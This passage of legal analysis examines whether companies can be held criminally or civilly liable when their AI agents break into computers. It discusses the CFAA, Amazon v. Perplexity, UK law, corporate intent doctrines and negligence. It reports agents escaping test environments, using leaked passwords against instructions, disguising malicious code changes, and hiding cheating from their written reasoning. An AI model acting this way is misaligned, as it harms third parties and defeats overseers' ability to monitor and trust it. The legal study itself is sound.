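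Specific warnings are therefore the most useful for proving a person's state of mind. A general report that agents sometimes escape supports a finding of recklessness. An alert that a particular agent is using a stranger's password is much closer to proof of knowledge, and a decision to let the agent continue may be evidence of intent. The warnings inside OpenAI before the July attack mostly concerned the misuse of its own systems. Whether the company as a whole knew what various employees had seen depends on how the law attributes knowledge to a corporation.

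### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeal ruling on whether an AI agent can "access" a computer under the CFAA concerned Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant shops on Amazon. The user asks for a product, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser carries out the instructions, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

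Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a federal trial judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation even where customers had let the assistant into their accounts.

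The judge was following *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California and other western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle as a platform's right to revoke a third party's access whatever its users have agreed to. The *Power Ventures* opinion compares the platform to a bank with safe-deposit boxes. A customer may lend a friend the key, but the bank can still turn the friend away if he arrives with a shotgun. On this view, a deployer can't authorise its agent to enter somebody else's computer merely by giving it a valid password.

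The courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), and the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

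The court decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so it did not need to decide whether any access was authorised, and it left the question of users' consent open. ZwillGen, another law firm, stresses that the court did not hold that a developer can never access a computer through its agent. The ruling also weakens Alston & Bird's prediction, made a few days earlier, that the trial judge's approach might lead courts to focus on the companies that develop and supervise agents.

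Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling sent the case back to the trial court, which can still consider Amazon's claims on a fuller record.

The ruling is only a partial guide to the Hugging Face attack. If an agent is a tool, the court has to look for the person who used it, and no customer was using OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had started them itself, on its own systems. Ropes & Gray note that the result might be different for an agent that connects directly to another company's servers, or for one with greater autonomy. The court also assumed an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th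 Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Even if a court found that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face through its agents, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally.

The ruling is awkward for ordinary deployers because if the user is the one who accesses the website, the user is also the obvious defendant when the agent accesses something it should not. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. The intent requirement is their main protection, which is a reason to be cautious about weakening it to hold AI companies liable.

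### The British statute

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same difficulty. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not succeed or have a particular computer in mind, so a modern Morris could not defend himself by arguing that his program chose its own targets. But Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI does not appear to have had the required intent.

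Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, sees a possible gap in the law for a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of serious harm. Section 3 of the Act narrows that gap only slightly. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, and it expressly includes causing such an act, which would fit an AI agent well. But the person must also know the act is unauthorised, so a deployer who believes the agent is confined to a test network does not commit the offence. Under section 3, as under the American reckless-damage offence, recklessness is enough for the harm but not for the intrusion.

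Parliament could make reckless release a separate offence. It would be hard to define the offence narrowly enough to exclude people who publish security tools or run ordinary office agents, since many of these tools and agents could do damage if something went wrong. Bailey also has reservations about amending the CFAA. He told Johnson that such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral and that it is unclear whether a change would help.

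### What prosecutors have done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and other applicable criminal laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or who use it during such access to further another crime. The order specifically mentions using AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that somebody later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

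The order creates no new offence and does not change the mental state that any existing offence requires, which only Congress could do. The instruction covers illegal access, so a prosecutor must still prove that the access was illegal. Answers stolen to pass a test are also not obviously data put to a criminal use. The order makes an investigation more likely, but conduct that was lawful on 1 June remained lawful on 3 June. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

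By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly brought criminal charges over the summer's intrusions. In August, though, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

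California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and OpenAI objected to being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The civil complaint relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

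## Whether a company can be said to have intended what its agent did

Courts regularly convict companies of crimes that require intent, usually by treating the mental state of someone who works there as the company's own. Legal systems differ mainly in whose mental state counts. When an AI agent breaks into a system and nobody meant it to, there may be no suitable person, because the only thing that looks like a decision to break in is a passage in the agent's logs.

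Suppose a software company tells a batch of AI agents to compile a report on freight prices using only public sources. On Monday an engineer, Ruth, sees an alert that one of them has logged in to a haulier's server with a leaked password. She assumes it's a one-off and closes the alert. On Wednesday her colleague Colin, who hasn't heard about it, starts a new batch with the same model and internet access. On Thursday one of the new agents finds a shipping firm's private database. It writes in its reasoning that the database is outside its permitted sources, then logs in with another leaked password and copies the prices. Nobody at the company wanted this or knew about it at the time.

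### The employee's crime

In the United States, almost any employee's state of mind can count as the company's. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to pay back five cents so that a firm of Detroit dealers would not ship its sugar by water. Such rebates were a crime, and a jury convicted both the assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, and the railroad, which was fined $108,000.

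The railroad objected that its board had never authorised the rebates and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies can be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents" when those agents act within their authority. It reasoned that companies conducted most interstate commerce and that immunity would remove the only effective way to control them. The Court borrowed the rule from civil law, under which an employer is liable even if the employee disobeyed express orders. American law also requires that the employee meant to benefit the company, as Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out.

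Federal courts have followed the rule for more than a century, though it has always had critics. Hasnas (2010) argues in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* that the decision was a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law.

If a temporary worker had done what the agent did on Thursday, the software company would probably be guilty. The worker would have entered the database on purpose, knowing it was off limits, to finish a job for the company, and the company's instruction to use public sources would be no defence. An AI agent can't take the worker's place in this argument, because the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The Court in *New York Central* was also attributing to a company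 the purposes of people who could themselves be guilty.

That leaves Ruth and Colin. Ruth's knowledge counts as the company's, but she knew only about Monday's break-in and did not intend Thursday's. The answer might be different for an offence that required only recklessness. If she realised that a break-in could easily happen again and closed the alert anyway, her recklessness would be the company's too.

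The requirement that an employee act for the company's benefit is also hard to meet in the OpenAI case. Even if a court read "AI agent" as "OpenAI employee", as Paul Ohm suggested, the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test, and stolen answers would have made its results inaccurate.

### Adding up what several people knew

Ruth and Colin together knew enough to see the whole risk, but neither did alone. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that a jury may combine what different employees know. A customer called McDonough had repeatedly used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the remaining parts, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted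 the bank on 31 counts.

The bank argued that this would punish it for negligently running a poor communications network. The appeals court answered that large companies divide information among their staff, so a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of it.

A conviction required both knowledge and a wilful failure to report. The jury could find wilfulness in one employee's conduct or in "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. There was evidence of both. A head teller had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer", and staff who suspected he was a bookmaker had not asked whether his withdrawals were reportable.

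Because of the head teller's choice, the prosecution might have won without pooling employees' knowledge, which is one reason to doubt how broad a precedent the case sets. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that the earlier cases do not support using pooled knowledge to convict a company in which nobody was at fault. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge this way under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against defrauding the government. It thought the method amounted to a loose kind of constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge the law assumes someone has.

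In the freight example, pooling employees' knowledge would establish that the company knew it was putting a model back online after that model had broken into a server. Knowledge of that risk would help to prove recklessness. Pooling would not establish that the company knew about Thursday's break-in, because no employee knew any part of it. Those facts were only in the agent's own record, and the doctrine doesn't count information that is only on the company's computers.

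A company's indifference to what its agents do is also a poor substitute for intent here. The bank had a duty to file reports, so its indifference to that duty could count as a wilful failure to perform it. The CFAA's main intrusion offences require intentional access, and indifference doesn't establish that intent.

The doctrine would matter more in a prosecution of OpenAI. The staff who handled the 27 June alert knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not. Under the Bank of New England instruction, OpenAI knew everything that either group knew. That knowledge mainly concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own network, so a prosecutor would still need to show that somebody knew of or intended an attack on an outsider.

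### From the boardroom to the senior manager

English law at first treated the acts of far fewer people as the company's own. A prosecutor generally had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice a board member, had committed the crime. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket charged full price for washing powder advertised at a discount, because the store manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was not the company's directing mind, so his failure was not Tesco's. The larger the company, the less likely its directors were to be personally involved in an offence.

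Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies liable for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this liability to every criminal offence, including those under the Computer Misuse Act. It came into force on 29 June 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the section also applies to certain companies from outside the United Kingdom.

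A senior manager is an individual who, whatever their job title, plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Unlike American law, section 250 does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. The company also cannot defend itself by proving that it had good procedures. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its manager's crime. It is hard to predict how prosecutors will use these powers. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version when Slaughter and May wrote in May 2026.

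An AI agent may well organise a substantial part of a company's work, but it is not an individual. More importantly, section 250 increases the number of people whose crimes count against the company, but does not change what those people must have done or intended. Ruth is probably too junior. The head of research would be senior enough, but reading Monday's alert and telling everyone to carry on would not amount to intending or knowing about Thursday's access. The company would be in real danger only if the head of research found out on Thursday that the agent was inside the database and kept it working there.

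The rule could make a company whose senior staff read the alerts easier to convict than one where only the on-call engineer reads them, although the first company is probably better run.

### Crimes of failing to prevent a crime

Failure-to-prevent offences avoid some of this because guilt depends on what the company did to stop the crime. Britain introduced the first for bribery in 2010, then added others for facilitating tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in 2023. The company is guilty if an employee or someone else acting on its behalf commits the underlying crime, even if no director knew, unless it can show that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it.

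The defence would suit AI agents well. In the freight example, a court would ask why Ruth could close the alert alone and why nothing stopped Colin from starting another batch. But the existing offences apply only when an "associated person" has committed a crime, with whatever mental state that crime requires. Software is not a person and has not committed a crime, so there is no crime for the company to have failed to prevent. The existing offences also don't cover computer misuse. A version for AI agents, such as the one Australia's reviewers have asked officials to consider, would have to define the harmful event by what the agent did, regardless of its state of mind.

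The United States has an older rule that makes individual executives answer for failing to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to the company's president, John Park, who left the matter to his subordinates. A later inspection found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction under the federal food and drug law, although the prosecution had not shown that he wanted or knowingly allowed the contamination. The prosecution only had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation and that he had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

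Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An AI agent can't be the responsible officer, but it could easily cause the violation, as rats did in *Park*, because the cause needs no criminal intent. The head of research in the freight example might be liable without ever having seen Monday's alert. But Park's offence, for which he was fined $250, required no guilty mind, while the CFAA's intrusion offences all require at least knowing access. Courts could apply *Park* to an agent's break-in only if Congress created an offence of letting an AI system get into other people's computers. Congress would also have to decide how severely to punish someone who may have done nothing deliberate.

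### Fault in the company's culture

Australia's Criminal Code comes closest to treating intent as the company's own. The Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) explains that the Code deals with a company's conduct and its state of mind in separate sections. Under section 12.3, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that openly or tacitly authorised or permitted an offence. The prosecution can prove authorisation or permission through the board or a senior manager. It can also do so by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

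The definition of corporate culture includes a practice within one part of the company. A research laboratory whose staff routinely close alerts and let runs continue might therefore have a culture of non-compliance, whatever its written policies. Ruth's single decision would be weak evidence of such a practice, but a long series of similar decisions would be much stronger evidence.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company's culture can count as intent when no individual had any. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that it can. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, takes the opposite view. It gives the example of a construction firm that doesn't enforce its safety rules, where a crane driver breaks them and kills a rigger. The firm could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but if its lax safety culture also counted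 as intention, nothing would distinguish that from murder. The guide concludes that somebody working for the company, however junior, must have had the required state of mind.

On the guide's view, the freight company did not intend the break-in, because no human did. Colvin's view gives a prosecutor a chance, but as the guide points out, if a poor culture can prove intention, knowledge and recklessness alike, the verdict no longer shows how blameworthy the company was. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) reviewed the whole regime after the Attorney-General referred to its complexity. The Code is simpler for offences of negligence, where a court can add up the conduct of several employees even if none was negligent individually.

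Bant and Faugno defend the Australian model in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, alongside a newer model called "systems intentionality", in which a court infers what a company intends from the systems it sets up and uses. The Law Commission of England and Wales considered both models but recommended neither. Systems intentionality would be persuasive against a company that kept using a system after learning that it regularly produced break-ins, because at some point the break-ins are part of how the system works. It is less persuasive after one alert, when the system's evident purpose is still to collect freight prices.

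### Making the software part of the corporate mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide. He warns that if courts can find a company guilty only through its employees, companies will become harder to convict as they replace employees with software.

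He takes the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. A company that relies on an algorithm to approve loans may depend on it in the same way. If the algorithm rejects applicants because of their race, it seems artificial to say the company has made no decision.

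The comparison works less well for an agent that goes out of bounds. Otto trusts his notebook and acts on what it contains, but the freight company had told its agents not to use private sources, and nobody approved or even read the decision to use them. Diamantis's theory is strongest where a company adopts what its software decides, so a monitoring system whose alerts the staff normally act on might well count as part of the company's mind. The theory is weakest where the software departs from what the company asked for, as it usually does in an unmotivated intrusion.

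*Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated trading, shows how a court has looked for human knowledge behind software's actions. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off market price data. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine's software sold its customers' bitcoin at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

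Quoine argued that the contracts were void because they rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But no human at B2C2 knew anything about the trades when they took place. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked whether the person who wrote the program had known, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the preset price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out, so B2C2 won on this point. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the trades.

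*Quoine* is a civil case about contracts, so it can't settle what a crime requires, but the majority's method is useful. The majority looked back to an earlier human decision and asked what that person knew about the result. This is manageable with a trading program that did exactly what its author had written. But nobody wrote the step in which the freight agent used a leaked password. The nearest equivalent to the programmer is the team that trained the model, and the question would be what its members knew about the habits training was reinforcing. OpenAI did trace its agents' behaviour partly to training, but it published that explanation after the attack, and a prosecutor would need to show what the trainers had understood beforehand.

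Mance's approach would make the plaintiff's case easier to prove, since any reasonable person who saw an agent typing in a stranger's password would know that something was wrong. But it is a test of what people should have known, which isn't enough for most serious crimes.

### Treating the agent's conduct as evidence

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts infer it from behaviour, attribute it to companies that have no minds, and enforce contracts against people who privately never meant to agree. Gervais and Nay think the search for a mind is a distraction, and that a court should ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular rule.

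They propose five factors: how far the agent acted on its own initiative, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky or sensitive the setting was. They also tested agents by making one approach after another fail. In fifty trials, no agent abandoned its goal for a different one, and some switched programming languages to get around the failures.

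The freight agent would score highly on initiative and persistence. The reliance factor doesn't help, because the shipping firm had never dealt with the agent. Opacity is an odd reason to find intent, since a company that can't explain what its agent did is less likely to have planned it. It is a better reason to relax the rules of proof, which Gervais and Nay also suggest. They would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that controlled a system but can't reconstruct what it did.

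The five factors do not make an agent guilty of a crime. Gervais and Nay say that an agent's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. For crimes, they look to the people who deployed the agent, whose recklessness becomes easier to prove as evidence accumulates that agents keep going when they meet obstacles. They add that refusing to stress-test a system may amount to wilful blindness, but this is true only in extreme cases, because a company that skips testing to save money will not usually meet the Supreme Court's strict test for wilful blindness.

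Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more structured way to use the agent's behaviour. A court would treat how strongly the system pursued goals as a proxy for intent, how well it predicted consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. It would then map how each developer, deployer and user contributed. Mukherjee and Chang insist that this is a method of weighing evidence and does not make the AI a legal person.

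The safety features are the most useful of the three proxies because they come directly from human choices. In the freight example, they would show that the company could detect a break-in but had no way to make sure anyone acted on the alert. The other two proxies need more caution. The agent predicted that the database was out of bounds, but Ruth and Colin did not predict that the agent would go in. A court that treats the agent's foresight as the company's assumes what the prosecution was supposed to prove.

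### What the agent's written reasoning proves

The sentence that the freight agent wrote before logging in looks like a confession, and transcripts of real agents contain similar sentences. A US jury could probably see it, because the rule against hearsay covers statements by people, and courts have generally held that it doesn't cover a machine's automatic output. The prosecution would still have to prove that the record was genuine and that the system produces accurate records.

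The sentence shows that the company's instruction reached the agent and influenced what it wrote, so the break-in wasn't due to a missing or garbled instruction. The timestamp shows that a warning sign existed before the login. Neither shows that any person knew about the sign, unless someone was reading what the agent wrote at the time.

An agent's written reasoning may not even be an accurate record of why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and examined cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are old models, but the result is a reason not to treat silence about an instruction as proof that the agent didn't process it. The freight agent might have processed the instruction even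 if it had written nothing about its limits.

An explicit statement is better evidence than silence, but a long transcript may contain several that conflict. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that everything was simulated. A prosecutor would quote the first passage, and the defence would quote the second. A jury would try to decide what a human defendant really believed when they acted, but it is unclear whether that question has an answer for a model.

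The agent's actions raise a similar problem. In *New York Central*, the trial judge let jurors infer a guilty purpose from secretive methods, such as a letter marked "private and confidential" and payments by bank draft instead of the railroad's own cheque. Some of OpenAI's agents put harmless-sounding labels on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. That also looks furtive, but the agents may have been copying human hackers' techniques from their training data. The railroad's own staff and agents carried out its concealment, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose those labels.

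Relying heavily on a model's written reasoning could also make that reasoning worse evidence. If one sentence could convict a company, developers would have a reason to train their models not to write it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Gervais and Nay's adverse inferences would discourage companies from deleting transcripts, but they would not help much if a company kept every transcript and the model had never written down the incriminating reasoning.

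The agent's reasoning becomes strong evidence when the prosecution can connect it to a person. Suppose the monitoring system had displayed the agent's sentence on Ruth's screen and she had let the agent keep working in the database for another day. The transcript would help prove that Ruth knew of the access and wanted it to continue, and under *New York Central* her state of mind would be attributed to the company. Records of who opened an alert, and when, may therefore matter more in court than anything the agent wrote.

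### Punishing the agent, or giving up on intent

If the agent is the only one that "decided" to break in, a court could in theory convict the agent. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered this idea in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on crimes that can't be reduced to any human's fault. They argued that punishing an AI would be coherent, because the law already convicts companies, which have no minds, and some crimes require no guilty mind. A conviction might also deter developers and express condemnation on behalf of victims. But they decided against it because it would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

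This is the right conclusion for agents like those in the 2026 intrusions. They own nothing, so the company would have to pay any fine, and it can delete or retrain them without a trial. A conviction could help the company by suggesting that the guilty party had already been dealt with. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also rejects the idea as impractical. More fundamentally, Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems are legally objects everywhere the law has addressed the question, so a prosecutor cannot charge the agent.

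Others would assign liability without looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin would judge the people behind an AI system by objective standards of conduct. Krook proposes strict liability for users when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers when their systems cause public harm or systemic risk. He would require intent only for a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. That offence would need an exception for safety testing, since OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both switched off filters to measure what models could do.

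The best argument for dropping intent is that every doctrine based on it gives companies some reason to know less. Junior staff can keep an alert from senior managers, and a company can avoid responsibility for an employee's crimes by replacing the employee with an AI agent, whose conduct isn't attributed to the company. The argument for keeping intent is that a conviction for an intentional crime should mean that the convicted party intended it. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching the concept of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law. They prefer endangerment offences, which punish people who knowingly expose others to serious and unjustified danger.

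An endangerment offence would fit the freight example better than the doctrines that attribute intent. The prosecution would have to prove that someone at the company understood how dangerous it was to put the agents back online and did so without a good reason, but not that anyone wanted the shipping firm's data. Colin had not heard about Monday's break-in, and Ruth thought it was a one-off, so the company might still be acquitted. The shipping firm could then sue for negligence, and Ruth's honest mistake would not be a defence if a reasonable engineer would have stopped the run.

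## Negligence and responsibility for an agent's acts

If the shipping firm sues the freight company for negligence, it doesn't have to show that anybody wanted the shipping firm's prices. It has good evidence on duty, breach, foreseeability and causation, so The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* is too pessimistic in describing the victims of such intrusions as having no obvious recourse. The firm's greatest difficulty is the kind of loss it suffered.

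### Duty, breach and the Hand formula

The two companies are strangers, so no contract sets out what one owes the other. American courts usually hold that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone its conduct puts at risk of physical harm, including property damage. In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders slipped away at night while the three officers in charge were in bed, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty, because the officers had control over the boys and an escape would obviously put nearby boats at risk. A company that runs agents in a sandbox is in a similar position. One difference is that the shipping firm's server, unlike the yacht, works as well as it did before.

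A well-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge *Anna C* came loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Keeping an attendant on board during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk of losing a barge in a crowded harbour.

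The Hand formula favours the shipping firm. After Monday's break-in, the freight company could have paused the model or restricted its agents to a list of approved websites. Either step would have cost little, and the alert on Ruth's screen showed that another break-in was more likely than anyone had thought. A court should also count all the harm the agents might have done to outsiders, not only the value of one firm's prices.

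Hugging Face could make a similar argument about the alert of 27 June. By then OpenAI's staff had seen agents scanning the network and misusing the package server, and stopping the run would only have delayed the test. OpenAI has a better defence for switching off its filters, because leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the test. The lost information is part of the burden of that precaution. A court would do better to consider precautions that left the test useful, such as closer monitoring or a package server with no route to the internet. In Anthropic's case the missing precaution was easier still, because somebody only had to check whether the test machines were online.

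Neither side can supply a reliable figure for P, so in practice the formula organises the argument but rarely settles it.

### Foreseeability and causation

American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and whether the harm was too remote. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically the court describes it. The freight company will argue that nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this password and use it on this database. The shipping firm will argue that an agent with internet access broke into somebody's computer, and that this had also happened three days earlier.

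Several scholars favour the broader description. Gabriel Weil and Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, both think it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Abungu (2026) builds on their work in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, adding that developers choose performance over systems that people can interpret, so they should not escape liability by pleading unpredictability they created. That choice is harder than Abungu makes it sound, because no developer knows how to build an equally capable model whose decisions people can fully follow. But a developer can choose whether to connect such a model to the internet. Abungu's proposals cover only personal injury, so they would not directly help the shipping firm.

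Published incidents also support the broader description. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of these incidents, a deployer knows or ought to know about this kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They are promoting a registry meant to reduce that risk, but their argument is sound without it. Awareness that agents sometimes break into systems is enough to show foreseeability, though not to prove knowledge under the CFAA.

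*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) describes a perverse incentive in which the developers best placed to foresee harmful behaviour have the least reason to look for it. Negligence handles this better than the criminal doctrines, because a developer that didn't look is still liable if a reasonable developer would have looked and found the danger. But the incentive remains where nobody can say what a reasonable developer would have tested for.

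To prove causation, the shipping firm has to show that a reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the login. It doesn't have to explain why the agent used the password. If Ruth had reported Monday's alert, Colin might not have started the new batch. Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own estimate that its new monitoring system would have raised an alarm before the breach. But an alarm would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who responded on 27 June let the run continue. In the confusion between Anthropic and Irregular, if a check by either company would have closed the connection, each company's failure to check was a cause of the intrusions, and neither can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

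### What the victim can recover

Suppose the shipping firm has paid investigators, replaced its passwords and lost the advantage of secret prices. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for it. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors negligently cut the power cable to a steelworks. The English Court of Appeal let the owners recover for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on four more batches they could have made if the power had stayed on.

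The usual justification is that one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people money, as a power cut does. It is weaker for an intrusion, because the agent entered one identifiable firm's server. A court could make an exception for the system's owner and still reject claims from the owner's customers and suppliers, but the shipping firm would have to persuade the court to make that exception. If the agent had deleted the database, the firm could try to claim the loss as property damage, although American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose. Hugging Face might find that argument easier to make than the shipping firm would, because OpenAI's agents changed its code.

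The freight company will also point out that the password had already leaked. If the shipping firm was to blame for the leak, most American states would reduce its damages in proportion to its share of the fault. Many of those states would award nothing once that share reached about half, and a few states award nothing to a victim with any fault. Hand devised his formula to decide whether a victim was partly at fault. The owner of the *Anna C* was seeking compensation and had to bear part of the loss because its attendant was ashore. Keeping a password out of public view costs less than keeping an attendant on a barge. Exposed credentials played a part in many of the 2026 intrusions, so deployers will often be able to make this argument.

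### Judging the people instead of the program

A negligence claim can succeed without a finding about the agent's state of mind, and Ayres and Balkin want other areas of law to work the same way. They point to two methods that courts already use when they can't tell what someone was thinking. A court may treat people as if they had a certain intention, for example by presuming that someone who acted knowing a result was substantially certain meant to cause it. Or it may disregard intention and compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

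Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require the people who design, maintain and run it to take reasonable care. Where a human would owe a higher duty, a company that uses AI instead would owe the same duty. For example, an investment adviser with a duty to put clients first could not lower that duty by handing the work to an agent. The duties would cover training a program, supervising it and hosting it for others, so the freight company could be liable for how it supervised its agents, and the model's developer could be liable for how it trained the model.

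They would give up the search for intent because, they argue, the law requires intent mainly to protect human liberty. People who feared punishment for an innocent mistake would say and do less. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it say or do less.

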